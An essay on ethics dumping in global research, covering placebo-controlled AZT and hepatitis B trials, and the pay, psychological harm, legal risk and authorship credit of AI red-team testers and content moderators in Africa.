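Lurie and Wolfe held that researchers owe all their participants the best proven treatment, whatever the local clinic can afford. The 1994 trial had proved that AZT worked, so they argued that researchers who gave a placebo were knowingly letting some babies become infected. They also denied that a placebo was scientifically necessary, because researchers could compare the short course with the full one to find out whether it worked nearly as well.

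Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, supported them in an editorial and compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men for forty years. She argued that if local care sets the standard, the same reasoning would excuse Tuskegee, because those men would probably have had no treatment anyway.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), replied in the same journal. They argued that a poor country's health ministry had to choose between the short course and no treatment because the full course was not an option, so only a trial comparing those two would help it.

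Suppose 8% of babies become infected after the full course and 15% after the short one. The short course is well worth buying if 25% would be infected without treatment, because it would prevent two in five of those infections, but it is almost useless if the untreated figure is 16%. The ministry can't learn which figure is right from a trial without a placebo, and figures from America may not apply, because the risk depends on breastfeeding and the mothers' health. The defenders also pointed out that the host countries had approved the trials and that their own researchers were helping to run them.

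In Bangkok, 37 babies (18.9%) in the placebo group became infected, compared with 18 (9.4%) in the short-course group. When the CDC announced this in February 1998, sponsors began to drop the placebo from other trials. In Abidjan, where the mothers breastfed, the short course cut infections at three months from about a quarter of babies to about a sixth. The risk without treatment varied from place to place, as the defenders had said.

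Another trial in Thailand used no placebo. Researchers gave more than 1,400 women and their babies longer or shorter courses of AZT in four combinations. They dropped the shortest combination when 10.5% of babies in that group had become infected, compared with 4.1% in the group given the longest. The critics' design could therefore produce useful results, but they appeared two years after the Bangkok results and could not show how either course compared with no treatment.

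The price of AZT could also change. Within weeks of the Bangkok announcement, the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, cut the price for pregnant women in poorer countries. A sponsor that defends a placebo on grounds of cost should first have to show that nobody could have lowered the cost. Although the trials proved that the short course worked, they did not prove that using a placebo was the only acceptable way to test it.

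### What the rules now require

The Declaration of Helsinki mostly supports the critics. When a proven treatment exists, researchers must test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may give some participants a placebo or a weaker treatment instead only if they have compelling scientific reasons and doing so exposes nobody to additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. HIV infection is irreversible, so the placebo groups of the 1990s would not meet the second condition.

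The CIOMS guidelines begin with a similar rule and allow at most a minor increase above minimal risk. However, their commentary discusses the case that divided Angell and Varmus, in which a country can't afford an established treatment and wants to test a cheaper one. It calls the use of a placebo in such trials controversial and tells ethics committees to seek expert advice, so a sponsor can still find some support for either view.

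India had a similar dispute. From the late 1990s, three large trials tested simple methods of screening for cervical cancer. The women in the control groups had no screening, although rich countries had used smear tests for decades. *Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026) also reports that informed consent was missing. Defenders said that the women were getting the usual local care, since India had no national screening programme. In Mumbai, health workers who checked the cervix with dilute vinegar reduced deaths from the disease by 31%, a valuable result for a country with few laboratories. But critics counted 254 deaths from cervical cancer among the unscreened women in the three trials. The Indian trials also ran for many years, so the women in the control groups waited much longer than any mother in the AZT trials.

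### Hepatitis B in Guinea-Bissau

The same argument arose again in December 2025, when the CDC gave the University of Southern Denmark $1.6 million for a vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau. The grant was unsolicited and had no competitors, according to *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical*, an article from the news service of CIDRAP, an American infectious disease centre. The host was the Bandim Health Project, which has worked in Guinea-Bissau since 1978 but belongs to the Danish university, so it could provide little independent oversight of the university.

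The trial would have enrolled 14,000 newborns. Half would have received a hepatitis B vaccine at birth and half at six weeks, when Guinea-Bissau now gives the first dose. WHO recommends a dose within 24 hours of birth because an infected mother can pass on the virus during delivery. Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), a reprinted BBC article, reports that nearly a fifth of the country's population is infected. People infected as infants are particularly likely to develop chronic hepatitis B, which can lead to liver failure or cancer.

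Everyone involved accepted that the vaccine prevents hepatitis B. The researchers wanted to know whether a dose at birth has other effects, good or bad, on illness and death, because some earlier studies in the region had raised questions about mortality. The government planned to introduce the birth dose in 2028, after which a comparison would be impossible.

The team's reputation added to the suspicion. Christine Stabell Benn and Peter Aaby, who lead the project, have long suggested that some vaccines do unintended harm. Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera, reports that Danish colleagues have accused them of playing down results that do not fit their views. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a well-known vaccine sceptic. All this gave parents and officials reason to ask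 who would interpret the results, though it does not make a trial unethical.

Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) gives an approval number from Guinea-Bissau's national ethics committee and the date 5 November 2025. But according to Africanews' *US-backed hepatitis B vaccine study halted in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), the health minister said in January that the committee's six members had never met before the approval. Both accounts could be true if someone issued the approval without a meeting, but that approval would have given the babies in the trial little protection.

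For some weeks, officials disagreed about whether the trial had been cancelled. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Confusion Over ‘Cancellation’ of Controversial Hepatitis B Trial in Guinea-Bissau* that an official of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, announced that the trial was cancelled, and that the US health department disputed this. The minister then called it "suspended or cancelled".

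**WHO's objections.** In February WHO took the unusual step of publicly condemning the plan. WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* objects that a shortage of resources cannot justify withholding proven care in a study: "Exploiting scarcity is not ethical". The plan did not include even basic precautions, such as screening pregnant women and vaccinating the babies of those who were infected. WHO also criticised the science because, without a placebo, families and some staff would know which babies had received the vaccine, and this could bias the results.

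Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) says that no child would lose care that was otherwise available, because no newborn in Guinea-Bissau routinely got the birth dose. It also says the trial would reduce the number of babies at risk. Bandim had considered screening mothers but worried about telling women they were infected when they might get no treatment. It had left out a saline placebo because the national committee did not allow such injections in newborns.

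Bandim and WHO both have their arithmetic right, but they compared the trial with different alternatives. Bandim compared it with current policy, under which all 14,000 babies would wait six weeks to be vaccinated. WHO compared it with what a well-funded team at the bedside could easily do, which is vaccinate every baby it enrolled, so that none would wait. In the trial, 7,000 would wait, and about 1,300 of them would be born to an infected mother if mothers are infected at the same rate as other people.

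The second comparison is more convincing for the original plan, because testing the mothers would have identified most of the babies at risk. David Boulware, who designs clinical trials at the University of Minnesota, made this point in Inside Medicine's *A newly revised protocol of the CDC-funded Hepatitis B vaccine trial*. A version he reviewed relied on mothers to know whether they were carriers, but most carriers in Guinea-Bissau don't know that they are.

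The home countries' rules support the same conclusion. Denmark has no universal birth dose, but it tests pregnant women and vaccinates the babies of those who carry the virus. The United States recommended the dose for all newborns for over 30 years, until a CDC advisory panel voted in December 2025 to limit it. CIDRAP's *CDC-funded hep B vaccine study in Africa suspended pending review, officials say* explains that the panel kept the dose for babies whose mothers test positive or have an unknown status. The original trial would have left many babies of untested mothers without the dose. That meets the Commission's definition of ethics dumping, but not Schroeder and colleagues' third criterion, because the trial stopped before it could hurt anyone.

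Guinea-Bissau's foreign minister told Reuters in February that the trial was "not going to happen, period," according to CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*. The Danish university put the study on hold in March. Bandim then revised the protocol to add a placebo and test the mothers for hepatitis B and HIV, and the national ethics committee approved the new version on 14 July. The university's board had decided in April that its ethics committee could only advise. That committee gave a favourable opinion in September, and the dean of health sciences gave formal approval on 7 October.

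The government did not accept this. The health minister said in October that the suspension remained in force and that he had learned from the media that the study might go ahead. Police raided Bandim's premises and seized vaccines. In early November 2026, one of the researchers said the trial had failed to get government approval and called its end a "significant setback" for African science.

If the revised trial would have vaccinated every baby of an infected mother at birth, the charge of ethics dumping against it was much weaker, and Guinea-Bissau has lost a chance to answer the researchers' question. But the country may now get the birth dose sooner. WHO's representative there says officials are considering introducing it in early 2027.

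The case also shows that local approval may not settle whether a study should go ahead. Bandim argued, reasonably, that national authorities should decide which studies suit their country, but in this case the ethics committee approved the study and the ministers rejected it. An AI laboratory could face the same problem if a university signs a contract for tests that the communications ministry opposes. The laboratory needs to find out beforehand who can refuse permission, and to treat a disputed approval as a reason to wait.

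### The Global Code of Conduct

The main attempt to prevent ethics dumping is the *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings* (2018), now presented as a code for equitable research partnerships. It has 23 short articles under four values: fairness, respect, care and honesty. Under the code, researchers should involve local people in planning, seek local ethics review and agree early on how the partners will share the benefits.

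Under the code, researchers should not do in a poorer country what a high-income country would prohibit or severely restrict. It allows exceptions for specific local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries do not have, but the partners must agree on each exception and publish their reasons. This "comply or explain" rule suits AI testing quite well, because it would make a laboratory write down why testers abroad work under different conditions.

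The European Commission's research programme and the European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership adopted the code in August 2018 and made it a condition of their grants. The publisher of *Nature* later began encouraging its authors to follow it. Schroeder and colleagues call the code a "stunning success" and report that researchers in over 40 countries were applying it by September 2020.

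They helped to write the code, however, and their figure comes from funding data. The figure shows where funded projects work, but not whether the code changed how anyone in them behaves. They report no comparison of projects before and after the code, or with and without it. The code also does little to bind researchers whose funders have not adopted it. According to Bandim Health Project's announcement, the CDC and two American foundations funded the Guinea-Bissau trial, and neither of the European funders did.

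### Health data for AI

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that ethics dumping may now be spreading from trials to AI. Developers of medical AI need large amounts of patient data. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how they can get it, and the AI Act and the medical device rules add further demands. The same data may be easier to collect in countries with weaker laws, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. The AI Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but van Kolfschooten and colleagues find nothing in it that stops a developer from training such a system on data collected abroad without proper consent.

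Companies ran placebo studies of the antipsychotic Seroquel in seriously ill patients almost entirely in countries such as India, Malaysia and South Africa, because stricter laws applied in Europe and the United States. The EU has since set rules for trials held abroad, and one proposal would set similar limits on data.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its central claim is thin. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite research showing that technology companies collect a great deal of personal data in Africa. But they don't show that strict European rules are causing this, which would require comparing companies bound by the rules with companies that aren't, or the same companies before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They also admit that the full scope is hard to trace because developers keep their data sources and contracts secret.

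Some of the data collection also has an innocent explanation. They mention a breast cancer detection tool that worked less well in sub-Saharan Africa than in high-income countries. To fix that, a company would need African data, just as a rotavirus trial needs African infants. The GDPR also applies to a company based in the EU when it processes data abroad as part of its European business, so the gap is probably widest for companies based elsewhere and for data that developers buy from others.

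Even if the claim about health data is right, it does not apply to red teaming, which needs prompts and judgements more than medical records and is subject to few strict rules anywhere.

### A test for red teaming

That lack of rules is a problem for anyone applying the definition. A laboratory that asks only whether the law at home would forbid a task will nearly always clear itself. The test below therefore also counts the laboratory's own rules for its staff and users at home. The test is based on an analogy from medical ethics, and nobody has tried it on real projects.

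1. Would the law at home, or the laboratory's own policy there, forbid or severely restrict this work?
2. Does the reason for that rule also hold in the host country?
3. Would the laboratory still do the work there if the host country had the same protection as home?
4. Who could suffer harm or get an unfair bargain?

The laboratory is dumping the work if the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the third is no. The second question allows for local adaptation. The answer to the fourth determines how serious the matter is, and it can reveal exploitation even where the first three answers show no double standard.

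**Lower pay at local rates.** Suppose the laboratory pays testers $30 an hour in California and $6 in Tamale, where $6 buys about as much as $30 does in California. Paying $6 in California would break the minimum wage law. Paying it in Tamale is local adaptation, because the law is meant to let people live on what they earn, and a tester in Tamale can live on $6 an hour.

If the company paid $2 because people in Tamale had few other jobs, it would be exploiting those who accepted, even though they consented. Paying less than Ghana's legal minimum would also break the law. Testers may fairly object that the Dagbani prompts are worth as much to the company as the English ones, and ask why it should keep the difference in pay. One answer is that very high pay could draw teachers and nurses out of their jobs, or make it hard for testers to refuse an unpleasant task. That concern is real but also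 convenient for the company, which could spend part of the savings on training or the testing centre instead of keeping them all.

**Disturbing content without the support given at home.** At home in California, the laboratory's policy requires it to limit testers to two hours a day of violent or sexual material, pay for counselling, and let anyone switch tasks without giving a reason. In Ghana it leaves all this to a contractor, which provides none of it. The reason for the policy also applies in Tamale, where a description of a child's murder is just as upsetting. If the laboratory would move the work elsewhere once Ghana required such support, this is ethics dumping.

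Bandim's defence is much weaker here than in medicine. The contractor might use it to argue that northern Ghana has few psychologists, so testers lose nothing they would otherwise have had. The researchers in Guinea-Bissau did not give any mother hepatitis B, but the laboratory would be putting this material in front of the tester. The fair comparison is with her life before the job, when she had no counsellor but did not need one for this reason. The support can be local, and a counsellor who speaks Dagbani or a weekly meeting with other testers may help more than a telephone line to San Francisco.

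This test only compares one group of testers with another. A laboratory that gave nobody any support would pass, so the test also needs a minimum level of support that applies everywhere.

A laboratory has a new chatbot that answers health questions. Its policy requires a full set of safety tests before release in the United States. The laboratory has not finished these tests, but it offers the chatbot to 200,000 people in Ghana for three months to see what goes wrong.

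In this case, the company is treating Ghanaians as a substitute for tests that it considers necessary for Americans. This is the clearest case of dumping, and the people at risk are users who never agreed to be testers. A wrong answer about a child's fever is as dangerous in Ghana as in the United States, and perhaps more so if the nearest clinic is far away. Releasing a product abroad first can be reasonable in other circumstances. Software companies often try out products in small, rich countries such as New Zealand, and it would make sense to release a Dagbani chatbot first where people speak Dagbani, if it had passed the same tests as the English one.

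The company could reply that doctors are scarce in northern Ghana and an imperfect chatbot is better than nothing. That may be true. Defenders of the AZT trials made the same local-comparison argument, but they at least ran a trial to find out. A company that believes its chatbot is better than nothing should also run a trial, with a few hundred informed volunteers, approval from a Ghanaian ethics committee, and a nurse who checks the answers before anyone acts on them. It should promise to keep the service running if it works. If the company would not run the same study in Texas with an equally unfinished model, it should finish the safety tests first.

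## Pay, psychological harm and legal risk for testers

An ethics committee would protect volunteers in a formal study of an unfinished chatbot. A tester in Tamale who spends her days prompting the same chatbot to produce threats and abuse may have no such protection, because it is unclear whether she is a research participant, a worker or a fellow researcher. Her status affects whether she can refuse a task, who pays for treatment if the work makes her ill, and whether she is entitled to pay.

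### Participant, worker or co-investigator

American research rules define a participant as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information. A tester who judges a chatbot's answers usually falls outside that definition because the research is about the chatbot. She becomes a participant if the researchers also study her, for instance by measuring how upset she gets. If she helps decide what the test covers and what the results mean, she is closer to a co-investigator.

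| Status | What it usually brings | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Research participant | Ethics review, informed consent, the right to leave without penalty | A minimum wage, sick pay, a union |
| Employee | A minimum wage, a safe workplace, often insurance against work injuries | Independent review beforehand, a right to refuse unpleasant tasks |
| Contractor or contest entrant | Whatever the contract or the rules promise | Most of the above |
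| Co-investigator | A say in the design, credit as an author | Pay and injury cover, unless an employer provides them |

One tester can have several of these roles at once, so a laboratory might choose the label that carries the fewest obligations. It could call its testers contractors to avoid review by an ethics committee, or contest entrants to avoid paying a minimum wage.

AI researchers were slow to treat this as a question of research ethics. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, checked how often papers that used online workers disclosed an ethics review. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 15 of 143 papers from 2018 to 2021 did so, compared with 193 of 268 in psychology journals. Most of the psychology papers studied behaviour, which makes a review more likely, but a gap remained among behavioural studies alone, with 10 of 22 (45%) disclosing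 a review at NeurIPS and 73% in psychology. Some AI researchers may have had a review and not mentioned it.

In 2021 NeurIPS gave authors a checklist on which to report the hourly wage they paid, and the share who disclosed payment rose from 12% to 54% in a year. The share who mentioned an ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. NeurIPS asked for ethics approval only "if applicable", and many authors presumably decided that it did not apply to their work.

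The conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) now goes further and requires authors to pay at least the minimum hourly rate where the work takes place, and to follow their institution's review process for research on people. Authors whose institution has no such process can use an informal one, such as a review by colleagues. The organisers can withdraw a paper that breaks the rules. However, the rules do not apply to a laboratory that tests a model and publishes nothing at NeurIPS.

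*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its account of its external red teaming, and that Anthropic has surveyed its red teamers' well-being. These measures are voluntary and self-reported.

### How trials pay people, and who pays for injuries

Trials pay participants in three ways. Reimbursement returns what they spent, compensation pays for their time and trouble, and an incentive is extra money to encourage them to join or stay. Suppose a mother in the rotavirus trial spends $4 on buses and three hours at the clinic, and the trial values her time at $1 an hour. She gets $4 in reimbursement and $3 in compensation. Another $10 for attending every visit would be an incentive.

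The CIOMS guidelines allow reimbursement and compensation, and suggest the local minimum wage as a yardstick for people's time. The money is not meant as payment for risk. An ethics committee must approve the amounts, mainly to guard against undue inducement, an offer so large that people join against their better judgement. Someone desperate for money might also hide an illness that would exclude them.

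Some evidence suggests that this worry is exaggerated. In two American trials, reported in 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues randomly varied how much they offered people to take part. Larger offers increased enrollment in one trial but not the other, and the researchers found no sign that the money led anyone to overlook the risks. Both trials were fairly safe and took place in a rich country, so the findings may not apply to trials of dangerous drugs in poor countries.

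Committees give less attention to underpayment than to overpayment. The meal and few dollars that the villagers in Anhui received were too little to be an undue inducement. A committee that looks only for excessive payment will approve a study like that one, and may make it worse by cutting the fee.

CIOMS requires sponsors to provide free treatment for injuries and compensation for lost wages, whether or not anyone was at fault. The rule covers psychological and social harm as well as physical harm, and researchers may not ask participants to waive their rights under it. If a child in the rotavirus trial needed surgery for a bowel obstruction that the vaccine caused, the Belgian company would pay even if the hospital had done everything correctly. European Union law requires member states to have insurance or a similar arrangement for trial injuries. American federal rules have no such general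 requirement. For research above minimal risk, they only require researchers to tell participants whether any treatment or compensation is available.

None of these rules covers an ordinary tester, so a laboratory that adopts them does so by analogy.

### Seventeen dollars each

Testers who compete for prizes instead of working for a wage can earn little. In March and April 2026, Zindi, a platform for data science contests in Africa, invited people to find weaknesses in language models used on the continent. The contest page, Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), lists $5,000 in prizes and 295 active entrants, which averages $16.95 per entrant.

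There were five prizes, from $2,000 down to $400. Teams could have up to four members, so between five and 20 people won money. At least 275 of the 295 entrants (93%) received no money, so the median payment was zero.

The organisers also used the work of entrants who won no prize. GSMA, the mobile operators' association that supported the contest, reports in its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* that 320 people submitted more than 42,000 test prompts, a slightly higher count of participants than Zindi's. The organisers kept 4,216 of the prompts, written by 307 people, for a published set of safety tests. At least 287 of those people were therefore not paid for their contributions.

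If each prompt took five minutes, the entrants worked 3,500 hours in total, and the prize money came to $1.43 an hour. Five minutes may be too long, because some prompts were near-copies of others. At one minute each, the prize money would come to about $7 an hour, though most entrants earned nothing. Paying everyone $6 an hour, as in the Tamale example, for 3,500 hours would have cost the organisers $21,000.

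Contests are common in data science, and people choose to enter them to learn, to build a reputation or for fun. But about 13% of the prompts in the final collection concerned illegal activity, and roughly another 12% concerned violence and hate. Zindi's rules cover cheating, bank fees and taxes in detail but include no counselling or legal help. A contest is a reasonable way to collect harmless prompts, such as questions about bus routes that a model gets wrong in Hausa, but a laboratory should hire people to write prompts on disturbing or illegal subjects.

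### Sama, OpenAI and the content moderators

Paying testers does not by itself make the work safe. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate to train a filter to recognise them. A TIME investigation in January 2023 found that about three dozen workers did this for between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and they described counselling sessions as rare and unhelpful. Sama ended the contract early, in February 2022.

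Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered its other costs, and that workers could see trained therapists at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited people's exposure and let them opt out without penalty. Those are good terms, but OpenAI seems to have relied on Sama's word that they were in place, and four interviews are too few to show how many workers went without these protections.

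Like labelling, red teaming involves hours of reading what most people avoid. So does content moderation, the job of deciding which posts a social media company should remove, and there is more evidence that moderation harms workers. Sama provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Its moderators worked with material from countries they knew, which can make the harm worse. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former science teacher who saw the faces of his own friends within weeks of starting. An AI laboratory that recruits testers for their local knowledge exposes them to the same danger.

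Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama recruited in 2019, sued Sama and Facebook's owner Meta in Nairobi in May 2022. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* reports that doctors had diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and severe depression. He says that misleading job advertisements hid the nature of the work, and that Sama fired him for trying to form a union. Sama calls the allegations "inaccurate and disappointing" and says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues. Meta argues that it never employed him. A ruling was due in February 2026, but the court postponed it.

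About 185 other moderators sued in March 2023, after Meta closed the Sama hub. A judge ruled that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts with Meta's software, according to a 2026 overview by Nothias, a researcher at New York University. In June 2023 the court ordered psychiatric and psychological care for them. Mediation then failed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop both cases.

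In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He had diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with PTSD and other conditions, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). The reports can't show what share of all moderators fall ill, because the people he diagnosed had already joined a lawsuit, some may have suffered trauma before they took the job, and he had no comparison group. But the reports are strong evidence that many of this group were seriously unwell almost two years after the hub closed.

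On 27 April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports, but they may find it hard to collect any money from Sama. The company announced job cuts that month when it lost another contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) revealed that Sama was selling its assets and closing. A week later The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was still calling for compensation and complained that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026). In the United States, by contrast, Facebook settled with its moderators for $52 million in 2020, according to the NZ Herald.

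A contractor's promise to look after injured workers gives them little protection once the contractor has closed. An AI laboratory can check testers' data most easily by making them use its own platform, but a Kenyan court may then regard the laboratory as their employer.

### What red teaming does to testers

Red teamers also have to produce the harmful material, often by playing someone who wants it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on how this affects them. Pendse and colleagues have since collected accounts of guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. In one set of interviews, people felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. Interviews like these can identify kinds of harm but can't measure how common each is.

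The most detailed measurements of psychological harm come from South Korea. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) had 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on, spend 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to insult people like them. The participants' distress rose sharply, by about one standard deviation. They also thought less of their group afterwards, though their personal self-esteem did not change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant had a pounding heart and began to accept the insults instead of contesting them.

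Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others from the same treatment. Nobody reported lasting distress during the week when the researchers offered free counselling, but a week is short. Without a comparison group, we also can't separate the effect of the insults from that of a tiring task. The study may understate the risk, because Kim and colleagues had turned away seven applicants with symptoms of trauma, and because snobbery about universities is mild compared with a description of a child's murder.

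The precautions in this study came from research ethics. An ethics board approved the study, staff trained in counselling watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time and keep the full $38. One participant stopped ten minutes early. This shows that a small team can provide such protection for an afternoon at a modest cost, though it is harder to keep up for months.

Screening also poses greater risks in a job. An applicant whom Kim and colleagues turned away missed out on $38, whereas a tester might lose her livelihood, and her employer might have a record of her mental health. A counsellor should therefore keep the results and tell the laboratory only that the tester needs other tasks at the same pay.

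### Prompts that are dangerous to write

Counselling does not protect testers from legal risk. Ugandan participants in the Amplify pilot who feared repercussions for queries about sexual orientation had good reason, because Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes the "promotion" of homosexuality with up to 20 years in prison. Rashid and colleagues do not report that anyone got into trouble. They discuss the fear mainly as a problem for the data, since nervous people write milder queries, but it is just as much a problem for the testers' safety.

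Dropping the subject would leave other people in danger. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its chatbot would help a mob find gay men in Kampala. Those men need someone to run that test, but the tester doesn't have to live in Kampala. Ugandans abroad could write the prompts, though their knowledge of local slang may be a few years out of date, and advisers in Uganda could describe the danger in general terms without writing anything illegal.

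If a tester in Uganda still wants to write the prompt, the laboratory should do more than warn her in the consent form. A Ugandan lawyer who does not work for the laboratory should first explain the risk to her. The laboratory should keep her name off the prompt, store the text outside the country, resist demands for her records as far as the law allows, and pay for her defence if the police trace the prompt to her. It should also state in writing that it commissioned the prompt, and let her lawyer decide whether to use the statement, because a letter from an American company might hurt her case. The laboratory can't promise her immunity. Some material, such as sexual content about children, is a crime to produce in many countries whatever the purpose, and no laboratory should ask a tester for it without explicit legal permission.

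These duties are an extension of the CIOMS rule that sponsors pay for social harm. No AI exercise has tested them.

Local law can also make it hard to pay testers. Rashid and colleagues say that legal requirements in Brazil may rule out paying experts directly, and Google is considering authorship, certificates and community events instead. They don't name the law, but Brazil has long barred researchers in most studies from paying participants more than their expenses. If that ban is the obstacle, it need not apply to testers with employment contracts, because it protects research participants. A laboratory should ask a Brazilian lawyer about this before it offers testers certificates instead of pay.

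### Terms for testers

| Term | What the laboratory promises | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A fixed hourly wage that people can live on locally, including for training and breaks | NeurIPS's minimum-wage rule; the figures from the African contest |
| Refusal | Anyone can decline or stop a task and do another one at the same rate | Trial rules; Kim and colleagues used a similar promise |
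| Exposure | At most two hours a day of disturbing material, in sessions of 45 minutes or less | AI evidence that distress rises within 45 minutes; the limits themselves are guesses |
| Counselling | Free sessions with an independent counsellor until two years after the contract ends | The Kenyan diagnoses, by analogy with moderation |
| Injury cover | Treatment and lost wages without proof of fault, from money the contractor does not hold | Trial rules, by analogy; Sama's liquidation |
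| Anonymity | Separate storage of names, payment records and prompts | The fears in Uganda |

**Extra pay for disturbing work** would tempt the people who most need the money, including some with a history of trauma. Trial committees try to prevent this kind of inducement, even though extra pay looks fair and miners and divers often get it. Paying testers the same for disturbing work but giving them less of it avoids the problem. For example, a tester might earn $36 for six hours, with two spent on violent material, one on rest and talking to colleagues, and three on harmless prompts. A colleague who spends all six hours on harmless prompts would earn the same.

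Pay should not vary by language within one workplace. Local prices can't justify paying a Dagbani tester less than an English tester in the same office. In Barcelona, more than half of the 2,062 moderators who lost their jobs with a Meta contractor in 2025 had begun legal action over alleged pay gaps by language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). No court has yet upheld the claim.

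Injury cover is harder to apply to depression than to most trial injuries, because depression has many causes and it is hard to prove that the work was one of them. A workable rule would presume that the job was responsible if a tester did many hours of disturbing work and an independent doctor diagnosed a stress-related illness during the contract or the two years after it. The laboratory would pay for some illnesses it did not cause, but without such a rule, sick testers would have to argue with a company's lawyers for years, as the Kenyan moderators have done.

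Confidentiality agreements need an exception that lets testers discuss how the work affects them with a doctor, a lawyer, a union, a labour inspector or one another, provided they leave out the prompts. Pendse and colleagues think existing agreements may already allow this, but a frightened tester won't rely on uncertain permission.

Anonymous testers cannot claim credit for their work. Testers could choose whether to be named for each subject, so a nurse might sign her queries about malaria but not those about sexuality.

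Counselling, insurance and legal help for testers would cost a moderate amount. Suppose 20 testers in Tamale each work 20 hours a week for six months at $6 an hour, for a total of $62,400 in wages. If a quarter of them need support, as in the Korean study, and each has 12 counselling sessions at $30, that costs $1,800. An insurance premium and a reserve for legal help might add another $10,000. Together, these protections would add about 19% to the wage bill. A laboratory that can't afford this should reduce the hours of disturbing work before it reduces the protections.

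## Authorship and credit

A laboratory can pay its testers fairly and still publish their findings under other people's names. Some testers won't mind, but a lecturer who runs the testing at a university in northern Ghana probably needs publications to get promoted. Researchers on clinical trials have the same problem, and medical journals have detailed rules about who counts as an author.

### The four criteria

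The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author should meet all four of these criteria:

1. Make a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the study, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Draft the article or review its content critically.
3. Approve the final version.
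4. Accept responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the whole work.

People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements.

Suppose that in the invented rotavirus trial, a nurse in Ghana spent two years recruiting families and collecting data, and a colleague rewrote the consent form after parents misunderstood the first translation. Both arguably meet the first criterion. The company's staff then write the article in Brussels and submit it without showing it to either of them. Because neither reviewed or approved it, both fail the second and third criteria, and the company can say it followed the rules.

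ICMJE explicitly rejects this use of the criteria and says that everyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to help draft, review and approve the article. But the company can still argue that the nurse's contribution was not "substantial", because ICMJE lists "collected data" and "provided and cared for study patients" as examples of work to mention in the acknowledgements.

ICMJE refers such disputes to the institution where the work took place, rather than to journal editors. In this case, the institution is a hospital that may want the company's next trial. Under revised advice from ICMJE (2024), editors should ask questions when the data come from a low- or middle-income country and no local investigator is an author, and they may reject the article. Listing one senior local doctor would satisfy most editors but still leave out the nurse.

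### First, last and middle

In health research, the first author has usually done most of the work and written the first draft. The last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the study or raised the money, and the other authors are listed between them. Guest authorship means listing someone as an author who contributed too little to qualify, such as a department head whose reputation might impress an editor. When colleagues do this as a favour, it is often called gift authorship.

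Helicopter research, also called parachute research, is a broader problem. Morton, Vercueil and colleagues define it in *Consensus statement on measures to promote equitable authorship* (2021) as publishing research done in a host country without adequately recognizing the local researchers, staff or infrastructure. An article can fit that definition even if it has a local author in the middle of the list. A lack of local authors may also have an innocent explanation, because contributors sometimes stay off the list for personal or political reasons.

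### What the counts found

Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues (2019) examined 7,100 articles, published from 2014 to 2016, on health in individual countries of sub-Saharan Africa. Local researchers were first authors of 52.9% and last authors of 45.8% of those with more than one author. In all, 13.5% of the articles had no local author.

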